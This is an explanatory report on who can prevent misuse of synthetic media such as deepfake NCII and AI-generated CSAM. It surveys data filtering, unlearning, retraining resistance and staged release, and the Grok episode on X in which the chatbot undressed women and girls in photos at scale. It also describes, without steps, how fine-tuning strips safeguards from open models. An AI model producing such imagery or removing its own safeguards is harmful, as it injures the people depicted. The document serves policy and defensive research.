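# Who should prevent the misuse of synthetic media: model developers, model hosts, app builders or content platforms

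## From trained model to harmed person: the companies involved and what each controls

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that an AI system has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically depicts a real person, place or event. Illustrators, brand designers and hobbyists use the same generators as people who set out to humiliate or defraud someone, so controls on these tools nearly always affect lawful work too.

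Before AI, skilled Photoshop users could already put one person's face on another's body. In December 2017, Reddit users did the same to women celebrities with a face-swapping model (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). Such programs still required expertise and gave uneven results. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), that changed with two releases in 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in April and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion in August, which let users produce a near-photographic picture from a sentence of text. Video generators became similarly easy to use and realistic in 2025.

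The worst uses of synthetic media fall into four groups. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude imagery of an identifiable person, real or fabricated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may also be real or synthetic. In voice fraud, a caller imitates the voice of a relative, colleague or official to get money or information. In political impersonation, a fabricated recording or picture makes a candidate or office-holder appear to say or do something.

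Several companies stand between a trained model and the person harmed. The model developer trains the model and decides how to release it. A model host, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, lets people download or run models on its site. An app builder builds a product on its own model or another company's. A content platform is a service where people post, share or find the finished media. The term "distribution platform" covers model hosts, app stores and content platforms. No company sees the whole path, and the companies best able to prevent an image from being made usually know less than the others about the person in it.

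### Four harms, different controls

CSAM is the simplest case for a company because the content alone determines whether it is allowed, regardless of consent. UK law bans it however realistic it is and however it was made, according to *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation whose analysts trace and assess such material. The law is less clear-cut in other countries. US federal CSAM law covers synthetic images of a real child, while obscenity law covers wholly invented children, and a district court ruling suggests that the constitution may protect purely private possession. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that some EU member states do not ban AI-generated CSAM at all.

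Companies can share a blocklist for material that is unlawful in itself. In hash matching, a service compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive files and blocks copies. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, was sharing more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. But NCMEC analysts review each file at least three times before listing it, and a newly generated image won't match anything on the list.

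A company can rarely identify non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) from the image alone, because the same picture may be abuse or something an adult commissioned of themselves, depending on whether the person depicted consented. A company that doesn't know whether they consented can refuse every sexual image of a real person, which also shuts out consenting adults, or it can wait for the person depicted to object, which usually means waiting until the picture has spread.

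Voice fraud and political impersonation cause harm by deceiving people, so uses that don't deceive, such as a licensed voice clone reading an audiobook or a satire placing a president in an absurd scene, can be acceptable. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the harm of a deceptive image to the decision someone makes by relying on it. For example, a fake payment screenshot costs a firm money when the accounts department accepts it without checking the transaction record. Checks by the recipient therefore matter here in a way they do not for CSAM. Labels may also help, either as a watermark (a machine-readable signal inside the media) or as provenance metadata (a signed record attached to the file), though Wu and colleagues point out that a valid record of how a file was made cannot confirm that the event it shows took place.

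### One image, from training data to removal request

In a hypothetical case, a man turns a photograph that a female coworker put online into a nude picture of her, and posts it. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind such an image into eleven categories, from training datasets to payment processors, and many of them are involved before he has the idea.

The path starts when a model developer gathers captioned pictures from the web. The developer can inspect the whole collection and remove nudity or known CSAM before training, a step called data filtering. Training data limits what a model can produce. Ding and colleagues report that a 2019 undressing program could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. This limit is looser for large general models. The IWF warns that a model that has learned "child" and "sexual activity" as separate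 concepts can combine them unless its developer adds effective safeguards.

Next the developer tests the model and chooses how to release it. At this stage it can still retrain the model, add refusals or withhold it, but it doesn't know of any particular victim. bdnews24.com (2026) reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* that in October 2026 the IWF was still calling for a law requiring companies to build systems that cannot produce CSAM.

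If the developer publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), a model host stores and distributes them. The host sees file names, descriptions, sample images and download counts. It can refuse or delete a listing, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Other people then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change what it can make, and they often save the change in a small add-on file called an adapter. According to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), an ordinary home computer is enough to make an adapter that reproduces a particular child's likeness. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined a dark web forum that offered 202 custom models, some of which offenders had trained on images of identified abuse victims. The original developer cannot see any of this, and a host knows only about the files that people upload to it.

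The man in the example probably uses an app and never handles an adapter. The builder has connected a model to an upload button, and the app's servers handle the woman's photograph, his instruction, the result and often a payment, so the builder is better placed than any other company to refuse. But if the app is made for undressing people, its builder profits from these requests, and the companies with leverage are the ones it relies on: the app store that lists it, the social network that carries its advertisements, and the cloud and payment firms that keep it running. These companies see a product or a customer account, not the woman, though they can still withdraw their service, sometimes to great effect. Ding and colleagues report that a site for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users closed in May 2025 after an unnamed service provider cut it off.

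Once he posts the picture, a content platform has the finished file and his account. It can delete the post, suspend the account and block identical copies. It usually cannot tell how the picture was made or whether the woman agreed, and if he sends it by encrypted message instead, there may be no company that can see it. A search engine makes the posted picture easy to find. The researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures, and Ding and colleagues report that more than 99% of the searches pairing a name with "deepfake" returned a sexual deepfake site on the first page. The search engine can remove such a result, but the page stays online.

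The harmed woman, last in this chain, is often the first person not involved in the misuse who knows for certain that she did not consent. She has to find the copies and ask each service to remove them. Countries differ on whether a service must comply and on when it loses its hosting exemption (the rule that it is not liable for users' material under stated conditions). Removal takes time even when an institution makes the request. In 2025, platforms took an average of 2.6 days to act on NCMEC notices about images of children.

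### A company's server or a private computer

How a developer releases a model determines how much anyone can monitor its use. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights (the model's trained parameters) and lets people use the model through its own service. All prompts and outputs pass through the company's computers, so it can check them, suspend accounts and quickly repair filters. In an open-weight release, anyone can download, run and alter the model. When someone runs it on a private computer, no company can check the prompts or suspend the user's access.

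The two releases of 2022 took these two routes. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only through its own service. By its own account, OpenAI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, screened the outputs, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual content past these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make NCII of particular people. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a licence and a filter for sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the system could switch the filter off. Within months, communities had formed around making non-consensual images with it.

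The comparison favours closed release, but the two models also differed in their training data. Stability AI had used a web collection that contained a substantial amount of sexual material and some CSAM. This comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the open weights.

Offenders' own advice is better evidence that oversight deters. IWF analysts have seen members of dark web forums warn one another against cloud services, because a company might retain the data and trace the user. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use these services. These forum members are cautious and technically able, but many less careful people use services that can monitor them, as the reports filed by those services show.

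Two qualifications matter for any rule that depends on whether a model is "open". An open-weight model can also run on a company's servers, where the model host or app builder operating them can see prompts and outputs just as a closed developer can. And a closed release makes checking possible but does not guarantee it. In December 2025 Grok, a chatbot that its developer xAI runs on its own servers, produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Open release also has real benefits, including independent research and local use without a fee for each image. The IWF puts open models several months behind the best commercial ones, with the gap narrowing, so a safeguard that exists only on a company's server delays misuse by about that long.

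### What the counts measure

A January press release from the IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), reported a 26,362% rise in photo-realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025, from 13 videos to 3,440 (3,443 in the IWF's later report). With a starting count of 13, almost any real growth produces a percentage in the thousands.

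AI images and videos rose by only 14% in 2025, to 8,029, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The IWF's two-year total of 15,036 implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. So the number of stills fell by roughly a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose sharply. IWF analysts suspect that producers switched from stills to video as open video models became available. Stills have since increased again. The IWF assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

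All these totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports to them. The IWF never sees files on private drives or in encrypted exchanges, so its numbers are only a minimum for how much exists. They do show that realistic video went from rare to commonplace within a year.

US companies that become aware of suspected CSAM must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and NCMEC has tracked reports connected to generative AI since 2023. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Amazon's AI division alone sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, from January 2026, explains what the first 380,000 of Amazon's reports were. Amazon had scanned the training data for its models and reported apparent matches to known CSAM. By Amazon's own account, none of the material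 was AI-generated, and it had set the matching threshold so loosely that a high percentage of the matches were false alarms. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which did not separate AI-generated material from matches found in training data.

| What the 2025 reports described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, other reports | more than 12,000 |
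| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | more than 3,000 |
| Some AI connection, role unclear | more than 133,000 |

The three rows on users generating, possessing, attempting or altering add up to the 182,000 reports that NCMEC attributes to offenders. These reports make up under 1% of all 21.3 million that the CyberTipline received in 2025, and four-fifths of the 182,000 come from the row with no text prompt. EconoTimes stresses in *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) that reports are tips and do not stand for separate victims or images. A firmer number is the more than 275 children, identified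 in 2024 and 2025, whom NCMEC knows to be direct victims of AI-generated CSAM.

Even less information is available about deceptive images. Wu and colleagues conclude that public reporting cannot measure how often current generators are misused.

### Four questions for any division of duties

Four questions help in judging a proposal that puts a duty on one of these companies: who can see the misuse, who can stop it before anyone is harmed, what lawful use the duty would prevent, and where the misuse would move next.

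The company that can see misuse is often not the one that can stop it. Kamachee and colleagues call developers and model hosts the critical bottlenecks because they are few, while apps and users are many. Their small number is a persuasive reason to focus on them, but a developer that has published its weights will never learn of the woman in the example, and the platform that receives her complaint can only act after the fact. Companies also do not always look for the misuse they could detect. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted such files had flagged just over 11,000.

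Different misuses cause harm at different moments. A synthetic image of a known abuse victim harms her again when someone makes it, so removal always comes too late to prevent that harm. A phone call using a cloned voice may cause harm within minutes and leave no post to take down.

A duty to prevent misuse restricts more lawful use when it falls on a company further upstream. A platform that deletes a picture affects only one post, while a developer that removes all nudity from its training data changes the model for every figure artist who uses it. A developer that withholds its model's weights also prevents researchers from studying them.

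The standard objection to acting at any single point is displacement, meaning that misuse moves to another model, site or country. When Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018, many members migrated to a dedicated site, which had more than 650,000 users when it closed in 2025. After public pressure shut down the 2019 undressing program, its code reappeared on a public repository. Kamachee and colleagues answer that friction reduces harm even where prevention is imperfect, because each move takes more effort than some users will make. Ding and colleagues found no shared database that tracks all eleven technologies, so when a host bans a class of models, nobody can yet measure how much abuse stopped and how much moved.

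## Stable Diffusion and open video models: what a developer can block before release

Nobody can count the abuse that a safeguard prevents, but changes in Stability AI's training data offer a rough natural experiment. The company released the first version of its open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. It trained that version, the one with the removable filter, on LAION-5B, a weakly filtered collection of web images. Before training version 2, released in November 2022, it used an automatic detector to remove adult images from the collection. The technical report for the third generation, SDXL, released in July 2023, gives no details about sexual material in the training data, though Kamachee and colleagues think the company had gone back to including it.

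Researchers compared what people did with each model generation on Civitai, the most popular host for models that specialise in sexual content. They added up the results of searches for three explicit words and counted the fine-tuned models with an explicit tag.

| On Civitai | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit search hits | at least 179,345 | 128 | more than 300,000 |
| Models tagged explicit | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
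| Explicit models for each non-explicit one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search, so the totals for version 1 and SDXL are minimums. The three searches probably also overlap, since one picture can match all three words.

Filtering can explain only part of the two-hundredfold fall in explicit models, from 37,075 for version 1 to 186 for version 2, because version 2 was unpopular for almost everything. The ratios in the last row imply that non-explicit models also fell about eightyfold, from about 76,000 to about 930. Relative to non-explicit models, explicit ones were about 40% as common for version 2 as for version 1.

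It is harder to establish why so few people built on version 2. The filter was one reason, and a Reddit user described the model as "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". But Fortune (2022) reported that imitating celebrities and particular artists had also become harder, which Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed to a change in how the model encoded its inputs. Users with no interest in nudity therefore also had reasons to stay with version 1.

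SDXL makes the filter a more convincing explanation for why users avoided version 2. SDXL was also a new design, so if users had just disliked change, they would have avoided it too. Instead they adopted it, and explicit use came back at a higher ratio than before. Three releases from one company can't separate the effects of data, design and taste, but they fit the view that training data strongly affects how useful a model is for explicit images.

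The counts are weaker evidence about abuse. Kamachee and colleagues counted explicit content as a stand-in for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) because searching for NCII itself is legally and ethically risky, and because people mostly make and trade it out of sight. Their counts include cartoons, pictures that adults made of themselves, and pictures of people who don't exist. If a filter drives away hobbyists while people who target a coworker or classmate find another tool, the amount of explicit content will fall without reducing NCII.

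### Ten open video models

Kamachee and colleagues also asked which open video generators people were using for explicit content. They took the ten families of general-purpose open video models with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025 and searched for each model's name on three general and three sexual Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. For each place, they calculated each model's share of the ten models' explicit results and its share of their other results. A model is disproportionately popular for explicit content if its share of the explicit results is larger than its share of the others.

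| Share of explicit results / share of other results | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| LTX-Video | under 1% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 1% / 6% |

Kamachee and colleagues single out all four of these models, but only Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leans towards explicit content on every measure. The other three do so on one measure each. Wan's lean is slight on Civitai, where it accounts for 94% of the explicit videos and 91% of the others, which mostly shows that it was by far the most used model there. Searching by name is also imprecise. Two of the ten models are called Cosmos and Mochi, and unrelated results for those words would inflate the non-explicit totals and make Wan look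 more skewed than it is.

Wan complicates the case for relying on data filtering, because Alibaba reported that it scored all the model's training data for inappropriate content and filtered on the scores. The technical report covers this in one sentence, without naming the detector, the cut-off or the amount removed, and Alibaba did not answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked. The filter may have been weak, or users may have trained the missing ability back in, but nobody outside the company can tell which.

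Most of the other developers disclosed even less. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical documents for all ten models and wrote to every developer. Only Alibaba and the developer of CogVideoX said anything about filtering sexual material, and CogVideoX's developer did so only by email, without details. Two developers reported testing for sexual content, but only Nvidia gave a real description of its testing, for Cosmos. None mentioned unlearning, protection against retraining or a staged release. Five had licences that prohibited NCII, a term they cannot enforce on someone's home computer. Kamachee and colleagues read only English documents, and a developer may have safeguards that it never describes. Image developers don't usually disclose detailed information about their training data either, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026). Publishing the detector, the cut-off and the share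 of images removed would take a developer little effort, and outsiders could then judge whether a filter like Alibaba's was serious.

### What data filtering can and cannot remove

A controlled experiment shows the effect of training data more clearly than a comparison of real products. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model several times and changed only the training set. Between 0% and 9.6% of the images in each set were unsafe, in nine categories that included nudity, violence and weapons. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them designed to produce unsafe images.

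Given prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, the model trained on no such images still produced them 16.6% of the time. The rate was 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and 26.4% when 9.6% were. Ordinary prompts led to unsafe images about 1% of the time whatever the training data, so filtering made a difference only when someone was trying to misuse the model. Filtering reduced nudity and sexual content the most, presumably because a model has to see what a naked body looks like, whereas humiliation depends on context.

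Friedrich and colleagues tried to reduce the remaining 16.6% with a stricter filter, which removed every image that any of four automatic judges flagged, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that the model assembles unsafe pictures from individually safe parts. A text encoder trained to avoid unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%, so a developer can do more than filter images, but it must choose the encoder before the main training begins. Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which develops the open-weight Flux models and supplied computing power for the experiment. The team could not legally test for CSAM, so its results do not cover it.

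A model's ability to combine individually safe concepts into harmful content matters most for CSAM, as the IWF's warning about separately learned concepts implies. The child-safety organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing depictions of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

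Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether filtering images of children out of training data works. Of more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in images, the best caught 94% but also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children. In a collection of billions of images, a 6% miss rate leaves millions of images of children in the data. The team then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and, as a harmless substitute for CSAM, tried to generate a child wearing glasses. With the filtered models, they needed at most 12 attempts to be 95% sure of success. With the unfiltered models, they needed three, according to Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist who worked on the study, in *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), a podcast from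 the legal publication Lawfare.

Nine extra attempts would hardly delay anyone on a private computer. On a company's own service, they give the operator nine more chances to notice, so the same filter is more useful in a closed release. Further training removed most of this protection. One filtered model then needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered version, and the other needed no extra attempts. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. They propose that restoring a blocked ability in an open model should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch, a standard that current safeguards are far from meeting.

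Research on language models is more encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites recent work in which undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a language model to be actively bad at medical text while it learned everything else. Bringing that model up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it took for a model whose data had only been filtered. These results may not carry over to images, because medical knowledge consists of many separate facts, while an image model can learn a body or a face from few examples.

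Fine-tuning a model can undo some of the benefit of filtering its training data, even when the new images are safe. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of attractive, safe photographs, its rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the models trained on contaminated data, but by a smaller margin. One likely reason is that the extra training made all its pictures more realistic. A developer that filters its data needs to test the model again after fine-tuning it.

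### Unlearning and resistance to retraining

A developer must decide on filtering before an expensive training run, but can apply unlearning later by training the finished model further so that it fails to generate a particular subject, such as nudity. Most current unlearning methods suppress the ability without destroying it. Kamachee and colleagues call them brittle because carefully chosen prompts or a little retraining can bring the ability back. Users of a closed service normally cannot retrain the model, so unlearning there only has to withstand the prompts.

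Researchers are trying to remove abilities from open-weight models in ways that survive later retraining. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two kinds of training. One makes the model worse at the unwanted subject and pushes its internal signals for that subject towards random noise, leaving little for later training to build on. The other rehearses harmless images so that the model keeps its general ability. The researchers applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then tried to retrain the model on pornographic images. A model treated with a standard unlearning method soon relearned to produce such images. The model treated with *GIFT* still produced noise or failed images after 2,500 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

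Kamachee and colleagues rightly cite this as a sign of progress, but the published test ended at 2,500 steps, so nobody knows how much more retraining the protection would have withstood. In a parallel test on painting styles, it blocked the style completely for only about 600 steps. After that, the model began to copy the pictures in its new training set, though it still couldn't apply the style to other subjects. Abdalla and colleagues protected against one subject at a time and warn that more sophisticated retraining could get around the method.

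*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) supports that warning with a broader test of four other methods of this kind, on art styles and image classification. Protection often failed when an attacker used a procedure the developer had not prepared for. Redmiles said in July 2026 that no such technique was ready for deployment and that her team had not seen any platform use one. A law that required tamper-resistant image models today would in practice ban open release.

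### Testing and staged release

Developers usually test a model the way a customer of a closed service would use it, by giving it prompts and looking at the output. Anyone who downloads an open model can also retrain it, so Kamachee and colleagues want developers to retrain their own models as an abuser would and measure how quickly the unwanted ability returns. None of the ten video developers reported doing so. Such a test doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but Alibaba would have learned from it, before releasing the weights, whether its filter made any practical difference.

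It also helps to know what a filter changed. OpenAI checked its 2022 data filters by training two models with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. This requires an extra training run, but a small model may be enough, because Friedrich and colleagues found that their results barely changed when they tripled the size of their model.

Producing CSAM is a crime even for a good purpose, so researchers test with substitutes such as the child wearing glasses. DiResta points out that red teaming, or testing a system by attacking it, is no legal defence. A developer can test directly for adult nudity, but has to infer the risk of CSAM from the two abilities that a model would combine to produce it.

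In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to a limited group or through its own servers, sometimes with a service for retraining it. The developer watches what people attempt, fixes what it can and only then decides whether to publish the weights. Staging doesn't make the published weights harder to alter, but it lets the developer learn about misuse while it can still withhold them. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that staged release is harder for academics and small firms, which may not have servers to host the model.

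### Likeness, consent and lawful use

Even a perfect nudity filter could not tell whether an image is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because it detects nudity, not consent. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned* that neither nudity nor artificiality can stand in for consent. An adult may use AI to make artistic nudes of herself, which a nudity filter would make harder. An edited photograph that removes a woman's hijab can be abuse, but the filter would not block it because it shows no nudity.

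A developer can also learn almost nothing from training data about who the victims will be. Removing celebrities' names and photographs may protect celebrities, but most private people were barely in the data, if at all. The abuser supplies the victim's face, either by fine-tuning a model on the person or by giving an editing model a photograph. Creţu and colleagues used harmless pictures to personalise their models to real child actors who were absent from the training data, and found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. Editing models are now common, and seven of the nine most popular on Hugging Face undressed an artificial test subject in June 2026, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

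To block likenesses directly, a developer would need to define likeness. Redmiles explains that computer scientists can define mathematically whether a model has reproduced a particular training photograph, because there is an original to compare. Whether a new picture is recognisably someone depends on who is looking, and a close friend, a fan and a face-recognition program may reach different answers. She doubts that a satisfactory mathematical definition is possible. Even if a model could identify the person, that would not establish whether the person had agreed to be depicted.

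The drawbacks for lawful users are easier to document. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that its adult filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to generate people at all. The company loosened the filter for version 2.1, weeks after releasing version 2. When Creţu and colleagues filtered out children, their models also became worse at generating playgrounds and, when asked for a "mother", young women. In 2021, OpenAI researchers removed all people from a training set, and the resulting model could not generate people.

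Friedrich and colleagues, by contrast, found no measurable loss of quality, but they removed only 1.2% of their images and used general scores that could easily miss a decline in figure drawing. How much a filter reduces quality depends on where the developer sets the cut-off. *Haste Makes Waste?* describes a cautious cut-off that kept more than 90% of one popular collection.

Some users objected on principle. A moderator of a community for AI-generated erotica told The Decoder that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw. Mostaque replied that users could add explicit content by fine-tuning, and that no critic had explained why one model should contain both pornography and images of children. The second point is strong, because that combination makes CSAM possible. But the option to fine-tune weakens the safeguard, since abusers can use it too. Leaving nudity out of the base model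 still means that someone must deliberately add it.

### When an unsafe model is already public

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a developer's restraint still matters, even though Stable Diffusion 1 and Wan 2.x are on thousands of computers and nobody can recall them. They give two replies to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. The first is that friction reduces misuse. They cite digital piracy, where removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, and note that many people who make NCII are minors with little technical skill. The second is that users gather around the first capable and widely available models and write software and guides for them, so each popular release influences what people build next.

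The history of Stable Diffusion gives the objection some support. Version 2, the filtered release, did not displace version 1, which still had about twice as many explicit models on Civitai as SDXL. People who wanted explicit images kept using version 1, and there is no sign that version 2 reduced the total. One can claim only that version 2 added little to the problem, while SDXL added a great deal.

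Video models show why a new release can still matter. Stable Video Diffusion was public from 2023, yet by late 2025 it had only 8% of the explicit video models in the Civitai count, while Wan 2.x had 62%. The shift was incomplete, since Stable Video Diffusion remained slightly ahead on Reddit's sexual forums, but people do switch when something better appears. The objection is therefore strong when a developer's model only matches what is already public, and much weaker when it is a clear advance. If Wan 2.x had been hard to use for explicit video, its users would have had to settle for a worse model or do the retraining themselves.

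The argument about friction is weaker than the comparison with piracy suggests, because everyone who wants a pirated film has to find a copy, but only one skilled person has to retrain a model to remove its safeguards and upload the result for others. Kamachee and colleagues themselves report that altered versions drive misuse more than the originals do. A developer's safeguard is therefore useful only as long as model hosts refuse to distribute versions without it.

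Misusing open models also takes less skill than it used to. Redmiles and her colleagues interviewed 28 people from online communities that make sexual content with AI, three of whom talked about making NCII. Members taught one another the technical work, and one had joined only for this help, which was the most active he or she could find. DiResta adds that coding assistants can now guide a beginner through setting up an open model. Fewer teenagers will therefore be put off by the technical difficulty, which deterred most of them in 2022.

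The period before release matters more for open models because later corrections reach few of the copies in use. Researchers reported CSAM in the LAION-5B training dataset in December 2023. Its compilers published a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use the Stable Diffusion models trained on the original.

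## Grok on X: one group as developer, app builder and content platform

xAI, unlike the developers of open-weight models, can change a safeguard in its chatbot, Grok, for every user at once. xAI also belongs to the same group as the social network X, formerly Twitter. When people used Grok to undress strangers in pictures around New Year 2026, sister companies ran the model, the app and the platform where the pictures spread.

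The most detailed public account of the group's decisions is *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which presents the findings of a five-month investigation by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada under the country's privacy law. The commissioner distinguishes three ways of using Grok, which differ in who runs them and who sees the result.

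| Way of using Grok | Operator | Who sees the picture | xAI's block on sexualised images of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging the @Grok account in a thread on X | xAI | Everyone who can see the thread | 8 January 2026 |
| The Grok chatbot inside X | X Corp. | The user, and anyone given the link | 14 January 2026 |
| The standalone Grok app and website | xAI | The user, and anyone given the link | 14 January 2026 |

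### A button on other people's photographs

Grok began generating pictures in August 2024 using another company's model, which xAI replaced with its own in December. In spring 2025, xAI let users ask the @Grok account to make pictures and, about a month later, to edit them. The account posted the results as public replies. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. This helps people retouch family portraits, but it also makes victims easier to recognise when someone edits a photograph to undress them.

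On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The button took users to the standalone site, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X. Within days, users were editing pictures to show women and girls in bikinis, transparent clothing and sexual poses, and some added blood and bruises. On 28 December, the day the companies say they learned of the problem, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked 12 to 16.

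The button was only part of the cause. Press reports of Grok replacing women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie go back to May 2025, and the commissioner found that most of the concerning images came through @Grok, which had been able to edit photographs since the spring. The button made the option to edit a stranger's picture more obvious and more convenient, when users could already see in the public replies what Grok would do.

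### Counting the images

Three organisations estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual: The New York Times (2026); the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse; and AI Forensics, a nonprofit based in Paris.

| Organisation | Period | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Nine days | Grok's posts on X | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
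| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | A sample of 20,000 images | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | More than 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | More than half |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | A later sample | People in minimal clothing | Close to 10% |

The CCDH used AI to help classify its sample of 20,000 images. It judged 12,995 of them to be sexualised and applied that share to an estimated 4.6 million images that Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times figures imply a similar total of about 4.4 million posts, so the two estimates of sexualised images differ mostly because the newspaper counted only women and described its estimate as conservative.

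None of the categories in the table measures consent, and the number of non-consensual images is unknown. The CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its estimate of 3 million sexualised images may include images of invented people, adults who edited their own pictures, and people who were already wearing swimwear in the original.

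The CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is extrapolated from about 100 pictures in its sample. If the sample was random, chance alone could make the estimate about a fifth too high or too low. AI Forensics found 400 images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that count includes people in any kind of clothing and could include 18-year-old adults. About 30 of them showed very young-looking women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Each sample of roughly 20,000 images therefore contained dozens of sexualised images of apparent children.

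Estimates of Grok's hourly output conflict. One analysis of 24 hours on 5 and 6 January found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, 84 times the output of the five largest deepfake sites combined. The most-quoted peak is 7,751 in an hour, but the CCDH's estimate of 3 million images over eleven days averages about 11,400 an hour, which is higher than that peak. The counts must have used different definitions or captured different shares of Grok's output, so together they show only that Grok produced thousands of these images an hour.

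### What changed after each restriction

xAI introduced its main technical restrictions on 8 January, eleven days after X had started its crisis procedure. By the companies' account, they stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people, and on the same day limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. People who did not pay could still use the "Edit Image" button and the standalone app.

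AI Forensics' second sample dates from five or six days later. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from more than half to about a tenth, which is the best evidence in this case that checks at the point of generation work. The drop doesn't show which check worked, because the refusals and the subscription rule began together. Some users may also have stopped because of the press coverage and the threat of prosecution. These figures are shares, so if @Grok was also making fewer images overall, the number showing people in minimal clothing fell by more than four-fifths.

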